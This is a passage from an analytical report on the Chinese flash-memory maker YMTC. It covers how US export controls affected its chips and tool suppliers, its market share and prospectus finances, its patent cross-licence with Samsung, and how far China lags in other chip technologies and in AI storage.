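YMTC's cut to 160 layers was not an attempt to escape the export rules either. A 160-layer chip is still above the 128-layer threshold, and the Entity List applies to YMTC at any layer count.

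Another possibility is that YMTC had too few imported etchers and could not buy more. Shorter stacks take less etching time, so the same machines could process more wafers. In that case, the controls would have caused the drop in layer count even if YMTC did little of the chip's processing on Chinese-made tools.

TechInsights' explanation is an inference, but a plausible one, because equipment trouble would help explain the low layer count. The taller chip that followed shows that YMTC could still build high stacks, at least on some of its lines.

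### Chinese tools in the new factories

Sources told Reuters in April 2026 that YMTC has worked more closely with Chinese toolmakers since the listing, especially Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC). This is clearest in its new factories.

| Factory | Share of Chinese tools | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | about 20% | about 200,000 wafers a month together |
| Third | just over 50% | due to start in late 2026, reaching 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 at full capacity |
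| Fourth | target of 60 to 70% | construction due to start in 2027, no formal equipment orders yet |

The fourth factory is meant to make flash with more than 300 layers, mainly for data centres, according to the Reuters report of November 2026. YMTC also plans a fifth. Each new factory would eventually process about 100,000 wafers a month, although some of that capacity will go to DRAM.

YMTC will depend on foreign machines for a long time even if it meets these targets. If each factory is weighted by its full capacity, the Chinese share of equipment across all its factories would be about 30% with the third factory and about 40% with the fourth, assuming a 70% Chinese share in the fourth. It is unclear whether the reported shares measure the number of machines or the money spent on them. The difference could be large, since a lithography scanner costs far more than most other tools.

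Chinese suppliers are much stronger in some steps than in others. Newspim (2026), a South Korean news agency, reports 2024 estimates by the research firm Frost & Sullivan and 2025 estimates by Bernstein. The percentages below are for China as a whole, and the last column is for YMTC.

| Step | Chinese share of tools in China | Position at YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping photoresist | 80–90% (2024) | not known |
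| Cleaning | 30–40% (2024) | mostly Chinese |
| Polishing | not given | mostly Chinese |
| Etching | 30–40% (2024) | Naura among the suppliers |
| Heat treatment | 30–40% (2024) | Naura among the suppliers |
| Depositing films | 25–30% (2024) | Naura among the suppliers |
| Lithography | 1% (2025) | foreign |
| Inspection | not given | still reliant on foreign suppliers |

Making flash memory requires only modest lithography, which suits Chinese toolmakers, but a flash factory still needs scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, China's most advanced domestic scanner, from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, is nominally good enough for 28-nanometre chips, but hardly any factory uses it in production. The MATCH Act's ban on immersion machines would therefore threaten YMTC.

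AMEC's 2025 annual report, cited by Newspim, says that its etchers for holes 60 times as deep as they are wide are in stable mass production on memory lines. Yole Group puts the depth-to-width ratio for the 232-layer chip at 109 if all 253 gates were in one deck. At the same gate spacing and hole width, a ratio of 60 would allow roughly 139 gates per deck, fewer than the 150 in the lower deck of YMTC's tallest chip.

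By this estimate, AMEC's etchers fall slightly short of what YMTC already does, but YMTC could still use them to make a chip with more than 300 layers if it used three decks. Tom's Hardware expects YMTC to do this, although each wafer would spend more time in the factory. It also reports that Naura is already supplying etchers for chips with more than 300 layers.

Chinese policy is also pushing up the domestic share. Under an unwritten rule, officials have been turning down new chip factories unless at least half of their equipment is Chinese, Tom's Hardware reports, with exceptions for advanced lines that have no domestic alternative. The third factory's share of just over 50% therefore partly reflects compliance, and does not prove that YMTC judged Chinese machines to be as good as foreign ones. Chinese machines are also easier to install in new factories than in old ones, where replacing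 existing machines is expensive and puts yields at risk, according to 임.

Local government is trying to bring suppliers closer to YMTC. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026) reports that 17 semiconductor companies have signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan in the Wuhan development zone where YMTC is expanding its supplier network.

### Whether the controls worked

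The same record supports three different verdicts.

YMTC's chip of about 267 layers shows that the controls did not disable equipment already in place, but it is much weaker evidence of what YMTC can do without foreign suppliers. The chip reached the market more than two years after the listing and at most eight months after Micron's comparable one, but YMTC probably made it largely with foreign machines, given how few Chinese ones its first two factories contain. It is still the best evidence for the view that the controls failed. TechInsights comes close to that view when it concludes from the 160-layer chip that China is "at the cutting edge when it comes to memory". Analysts cited by Reuters likewise rate YMTC's Xtacking 4.0 design as equal to the products of leaders such as Samsung. If the controls have failed, YMTC should soon ship chips with more than 300 layers in volume and cut its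 lag back to a few months.

**One view is that the controls set YMTC back by years.** The main evidence for this also comes from TechInsights, in its explanation of the 160-layer chip and its earlier forecast that sanctions would hold the company back. YMTC's progress did slow, with its layer count rising by 81% from the 128-layer chip to the 232-layer one but by only about 15% in the next step. Micron's count rose by just 19% between July 2022 and July 2024 without any such restrictions, so most of YMTC's slowdown may have had nothing to do with the controls.

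The gap in chips with more than 300 layers is better evidence, since YMTC trails SK hynix by at least 20 months. If YMTC doesn't make such chips in volume until its fourth factory is running, the lag will probably exceed three years. If this view is right, the third factory should struggle with yields, and the gap should widen as imported machines age.

The controls sped up China's tool industry. The obvious evidence is YMTC's jump from 20% Chinese tools to more than 50%. The share also rose nationally, from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Tom's Hardware argues that a tighter ban would strengthen the case for building YMTC's next factories with domestic equipment.

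It is uncertain how much of this the controls caused. China was already trying to build its own chip supply chain under the "Made in China 2025" plan, and *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) attributes the toolmakers' growth to AI investment and new memory capacity as well as to replacing imports. If the controls have changed the industry permanently, YMTC should keep buying Chinese machines even if Washington relaxes the rules, and the domestic share should start to rise in lithography and inspection.

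The evidence so far suggests that the controls delayed YMTC but also strengthened its suppliers, rather than failing outright. The third factory will be the first good test of whether the damage lasts, because it is the first where most of the machines are Chinese. If it can make chips of about 267 layers at yields close to those of the older factories, the damage was probably temporary. TechInsights' explanation of the 160-layer design will be much more plausible if YMTC has to use the factory for chips with fewer layers.

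## What flash memory says about China's other chips

Market data and YMTC's prospectus cover much of what teardowns cannot, including how much flash the company sells and what customers pay for it.

### YMTC's share of the market

YMTC shipped 14% of the world's flash capacity in the second quarter of 2026, passing Kioxia to become the third-largest maker by that measure, according to Counterpoint Research's *Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three* (2026). Counterpoint ranked it fifth by revenue. Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) again puts it third by bits and fifth by revenue.

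| Maker | Bit share, Q2 2026 | Revenue share, Q2 2026 | Bit share, Q3 2026 | Revenue share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 25% | 28% | 24% | 28% |
| SK hynix | 22% | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| YMTC | 14% | 14% | 16% | 13% |

Dividing a maker's revenue share by its bit share gives its average price relative to the industry's. In the third quarter, YMTC's price was about 19% below average and Samsung's was 17% above, so YMTC earned roughly 30% less per bit than Samsung. In the second quarter, YMTC's price was close to the average. It ranked fifth that quarter, but very close to the makers just above it. Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026) gives Micron 15% of revenue and Kioxia and YMTC 14% each.

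YMTC's August 2026 prospectus uses TrendForce data to rank the company third by both revenue and bits in the first quarter. Counterpoint's revenue figures are consistent with this, because they put YMTC level with Kioxia at 14%, one percentage point ahead of Micron and SanDisk. But Counterpoint ranked Kioxia third by bits. TrendForce's third-quarter ranking cannot resolve the disagreement because it covers only listed companies and so excludes YMTC (IT之家, *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%*, 2026).

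YMTC's accounts offer a check on these estimates. Flash brought in about $6.8 billion, or 96% of its first-quarter revenue. The five other large makers together earned $38.9 billion, according to TrendForce data cited in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火* (雅萱, 2026). That gives YMTC about 15% of the six companies' combined total, close to Counterpoint's figure.

YMTC's lower revenue rank comes mainly from its weakness in data-centre drives. These made up 48% of all flash capacity shipped in the second quarter, up from 26% a year earlier, and buyers pay far more per bit for them than for consumer products. YMTC still sells mostly to consumer markets. Drives of every kind brought in only 10% of its first-quarter revenue, compared with 51% from bare chips and 36% from storage for phones and similar devices. Other companies may build some of the bare chips into data-centre drives, so the 10%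 could understate YMTC's presence in that market.

Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* attributes YMTC's absence from Western servers to the Entity List. The listing does not forbid anyone to buy YMTC's chips, so the barrier is the political risk that Apple ran into in 2022. YMTC also acknowledges in its prospectus, according to Caijing magazine, that its high-value enterprise products still trail those of foreign rivals. It already sells a fast data-centre drive, the PE522, according to Club386's *This Chinese NAND maker just overtook Sandisk and Micron*, and Counterpoint reports that the company planned to sell more such drives in the second half of 2026.

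YMTC's volume will probably keep growing whatever happens to its layer count. It has told investors that it aims to be the world's largest flash maker by the end of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker*. The research firm Omdia's forecasts are more modest. *China's YMTC projected to overtake SK hynix in NAND wafer input* (Jie, 2026) reports that Omdia expects YMTC to start 666,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2027, up from 345,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and 48% more than SK hynix. For 2027 as a whole, Omdia expects Samsung to produce almost twice as many wafers as YMTC.

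Omdia's figure for early 2026 works out to 115,000 wafers a month, well below the 200,000 that other reports give for YMTC's first two factories. Omdia may be counting each pair of wafers that YMTC bonds together as one wafer.

### Price and technology in the prospectus

YMTC's finances improved dramatically between 2023 and early 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 18.7 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
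| Net profit (billion yuan) | −19.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 33.4 |
| Gross margin | 5.5% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 76.8% |

Very little of the latest jump in YMTC's gross profit per unit came from better technology. Its average flash price in the first quarter of 2026 was 173% higher than in 2025, and its unit cost was 9% lower. If the average price in 2025 is set at 100, the price rose to 273, and the reported flash margin of 78.7% implies that unit cost fell from 64 to 58. Gross profit per unit therefore grew by 179, of which 173, or about 97%, came from the higher price and 6 from the lower cost.

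Even the fall in cost is only an upper limit on what technology contributed in that period, because cheaper materials and fully depreciated machines lower the cost per bit just as denser chips do. YMTC's factories were already almost full in 2025, so fuller use of them does not explain the fall.

Flash prices rose across the industry. KrASIA's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* cites an Omdia forecast that they would rise by more than 250% in 2026. SK hynix had a gross margin of 79.3% in the first quarter and Micron 74.4%, although both figures include DRAM. YMTC's similar margin on flash does not show that its costs are similar. At these prices, a maker whose unit costs were 20% above YMTC's would still have a margin of about 74%. At 2025 prices, the same 20% difference would have reduced the margin from 36% to 23%.

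YMTC's profit has even moved in the opposite direction from its technical standing. The company made its largest loss in 2023, soon after its technology had come within months of Micron's, and its largest profit in early 2026, about a year after SK hynix passed 300 layers. The 2023 loss included 11.4 billion yuan in write-downs of unsold stock, which reflect the slump more than the quality of the chips.

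YMTC's earnings still matter for future technology. The company spent 96.4 billion yuan on factories, equipment and other long-term assets between January 2023 and March 2026, about 55% of its revenue over the period. Its profit in one quarter roughly matched the 33 billion yuan it hopes to raise from its share listing. Counterpoint's MS Hwang thinks a flash maker needs at least a 15% market share to fund its own investment, according to TweakTown, and YMTC is now around that level. But TrendForce expects flash supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 if consumer demand stays weak, just as YMTC's third factory adds output.

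### The patent deal with Samsung

A patent cross-licence that YMTC signed in 2025, which lets each company use the other's patents, is stronger evidence of its technical standing. The prospectus describes the other party only as a leading international chipmaker. Huxiu names Samsung, and press reports from that year are consistent with this. TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Patent from China’s YMTC* (2025) relayed a report that Samsung would use YMTC's patents from Samsung's tenth generation of flash onwards, and that SK hynix was negotiating its own deal. Mobile World Live, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily, described Samsung's agreement as a cross-licence.

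The deal suggests that Samsung, which bonds wafers in its newest design, thought YMTC's hybrid bonding patents would be costly or risky to design around. TrendForce's *China’s YMTC Dominates Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025) reports that Samsung and SK hynix had disclosed fewer such patents than YMTC.

However, YMTC licensed a "foundational portfolio" of bonding patents from the American company Xperi rather than inventing the underlying method itself. Its own contribution was to use bonding in mass-produced 3D NAND before its rivals did. Samsung's licence from YMTC also doesn't show which company can bond wafers more cheaply or with better yields. Samsung may have signed partly to avoid lawsuits, and YMTC gained access to Samsung's patents in return.

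### How far behind China is in other chips

YMTC trails by a year or two in flash memory, but Chinese companies lag much further behind in most other parts of the chip industry.

| Technology | Measure | China | Leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | Volume production above 300 layers | None known by December 2026 | SK hynix, by early 2025 | At least 20 months |
| DRAM | First DDR5 memory modules on sale | CXMT, late 2024 | Late 2021 | About 3 years |
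| High-bandwidth memory | Start of mass production of HBM3 | CXMT, planned for 2026 | SK hynix, mid-2022 | About 4 years if CXMT kept to its plan |
| Advanced logic | First phone processor of the 5-nanometre class | SMIC, late 2025 | TSMC, late 2020 | About 5 years |
| Lithography tools | Scanners for 28-nanometre chips in regular factory use | Hardly any domestic ones by 2026 | By 2011 | About 15 years |

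These lags are only roughly comparable. The DRAM and logic figures date from product launches in 2024 and 2025, and the lags may have changed since. The lithography figure covers machines built in China, whereas the chip figures measure what Chinese companies can make with mostly foreign machines.

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, has kept advancing. It ranks fourth in the world by DRAM shipments, according to Huxiu. Li reports that it has brought high-k materials, which insulate better in very small structures, into mass production and has broadened its plans for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

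SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, probably lags by more than five years. TechInsights examined the Huawei phone processor that SMIC made in late 2025 and found its features much less densely packed than those of 5-nanometre chips from Samsung and from TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. By then, TSMC was already making 2-nanometre chips.

The main reason for the difference is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. SMIC instead exposes the same layer several times with older immersion scanners, which adds steps, cost and opportunities for error. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

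YMTC avoids this obstacle because flash gains capacity from taller stacks rather than finer printing. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of system semiconductor engineering quoted by Asianet Newsable, calls flash "less dependent on leading-edge lithography than DRAM or foundry processes" and says Chinese companies can therefore advance in it more easily under sanctions. DRAM falls between flash and foundry processes in its dependence on lithography. Micron made several leading generations of DRAM without EUV before adopting it in 2025, so CXMT can advance fairly far with older scanners.

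YMTC and CXMT both date from 2016 and had state backing, and their revenues in the first quarter of 2026 were similar, at 47 billion and 51 billion yuan. Age or money alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in their lags. But two companies are too few to isolate the effect of lithography, and YMTC also benefited from choosing an unusual design that its rivals later adopted.

A forecast for China's other chips based on flash would have been badly wrong in 2022. In November of that year, YMTC was at most four months behind Micron in flash. Nine months later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, about five years after the first phones with 7-nanometre chips from TSMC.

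### What YMTC's skills could carry over

Bonding is the YMTC skill most likely to help China make other chips. HBM makers now join DRAM chips mostly with tiny solder bumps, and hybrid bonding would allow thinner stacks with more connections. YMTC has years of experience preparing and aligning copper contacts less than a micrometre apart.

But stacking many chips is harder than joining two wafers. YMTC bonds whole wafers, so it cannot discard a faulty chip before joining it to a good one. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work and none can be repaired, 81% of two-layer stacks will work, but only 43% of eight-layer ones. HBM makers avoid much of this loss by testing chips first and stacking only the good ones, which requires placing thin individual chips very precisely. They also need good DRAM to stack, and YMTC has only begun to move into DRAM.

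High-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips to give an AI processor a large, fast store to read from, is closer to what YMTC already does. According to Huxiu, a late 2025 paper by YMTC's chairman and two of its senior engineers presents Xtacking as a general manufacturing capability and high-bandwidth flash as a possible next market. Flash is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing, so high-bandwidth flash would suit data that a processor reads often but rarely changes, and would supplement HBM rather than replace it.

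YMTC may also help other Chinese chipmakers through its suppliers. When it tests domestic etching and deposition machines in mass production, the toolmakers learn things they can use in machines for DRAM and logic. SMIC's use of repeated exposures adds many etching and deposition steps, so better Chinese tools for those steps would help it too, though it would still need its scanners.

### What storage adds to AI

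AI developers use flash to hold training data and save copies of a model during training, so that a failed run can resume. Once the model is in use, flash can also hold databases that the model searches and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results so that the processor does not have to recompute them. TrendForce attributes much of the growth in demand for data-centre drives in the third quarter of 2026 to these last two uses.

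Flash does no computation, though, and it is too slow to act as an AI processor's main memory. YMTC's PE522 drive reads about 14 gigabytes a second, while a single stack of HBM3 can deliver around 819. Suppose a processor must read all 70 gigabytes of a model's weights (the learned numbers it computes with) to produce each word. Reading them from the drive would take about five seconds per word, while reading them from one HBM3 stack would take less than a tenth of a second. AI processors use several stacks at once.

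More flash from YMTC therefore does little to relieve China's shortages of AI processors and HBM. The United States has restricted sales of both to China, whereas Chinese buyers can still get flash from Samsung and SK hynix, which make it in Xi'an and Dalian. YMTC's main contribution to AI is a more secure supply of storage. This matters more in a shortage, and TrendForce reports that long-term contracts already cover half of the world's flash supply for 2027.
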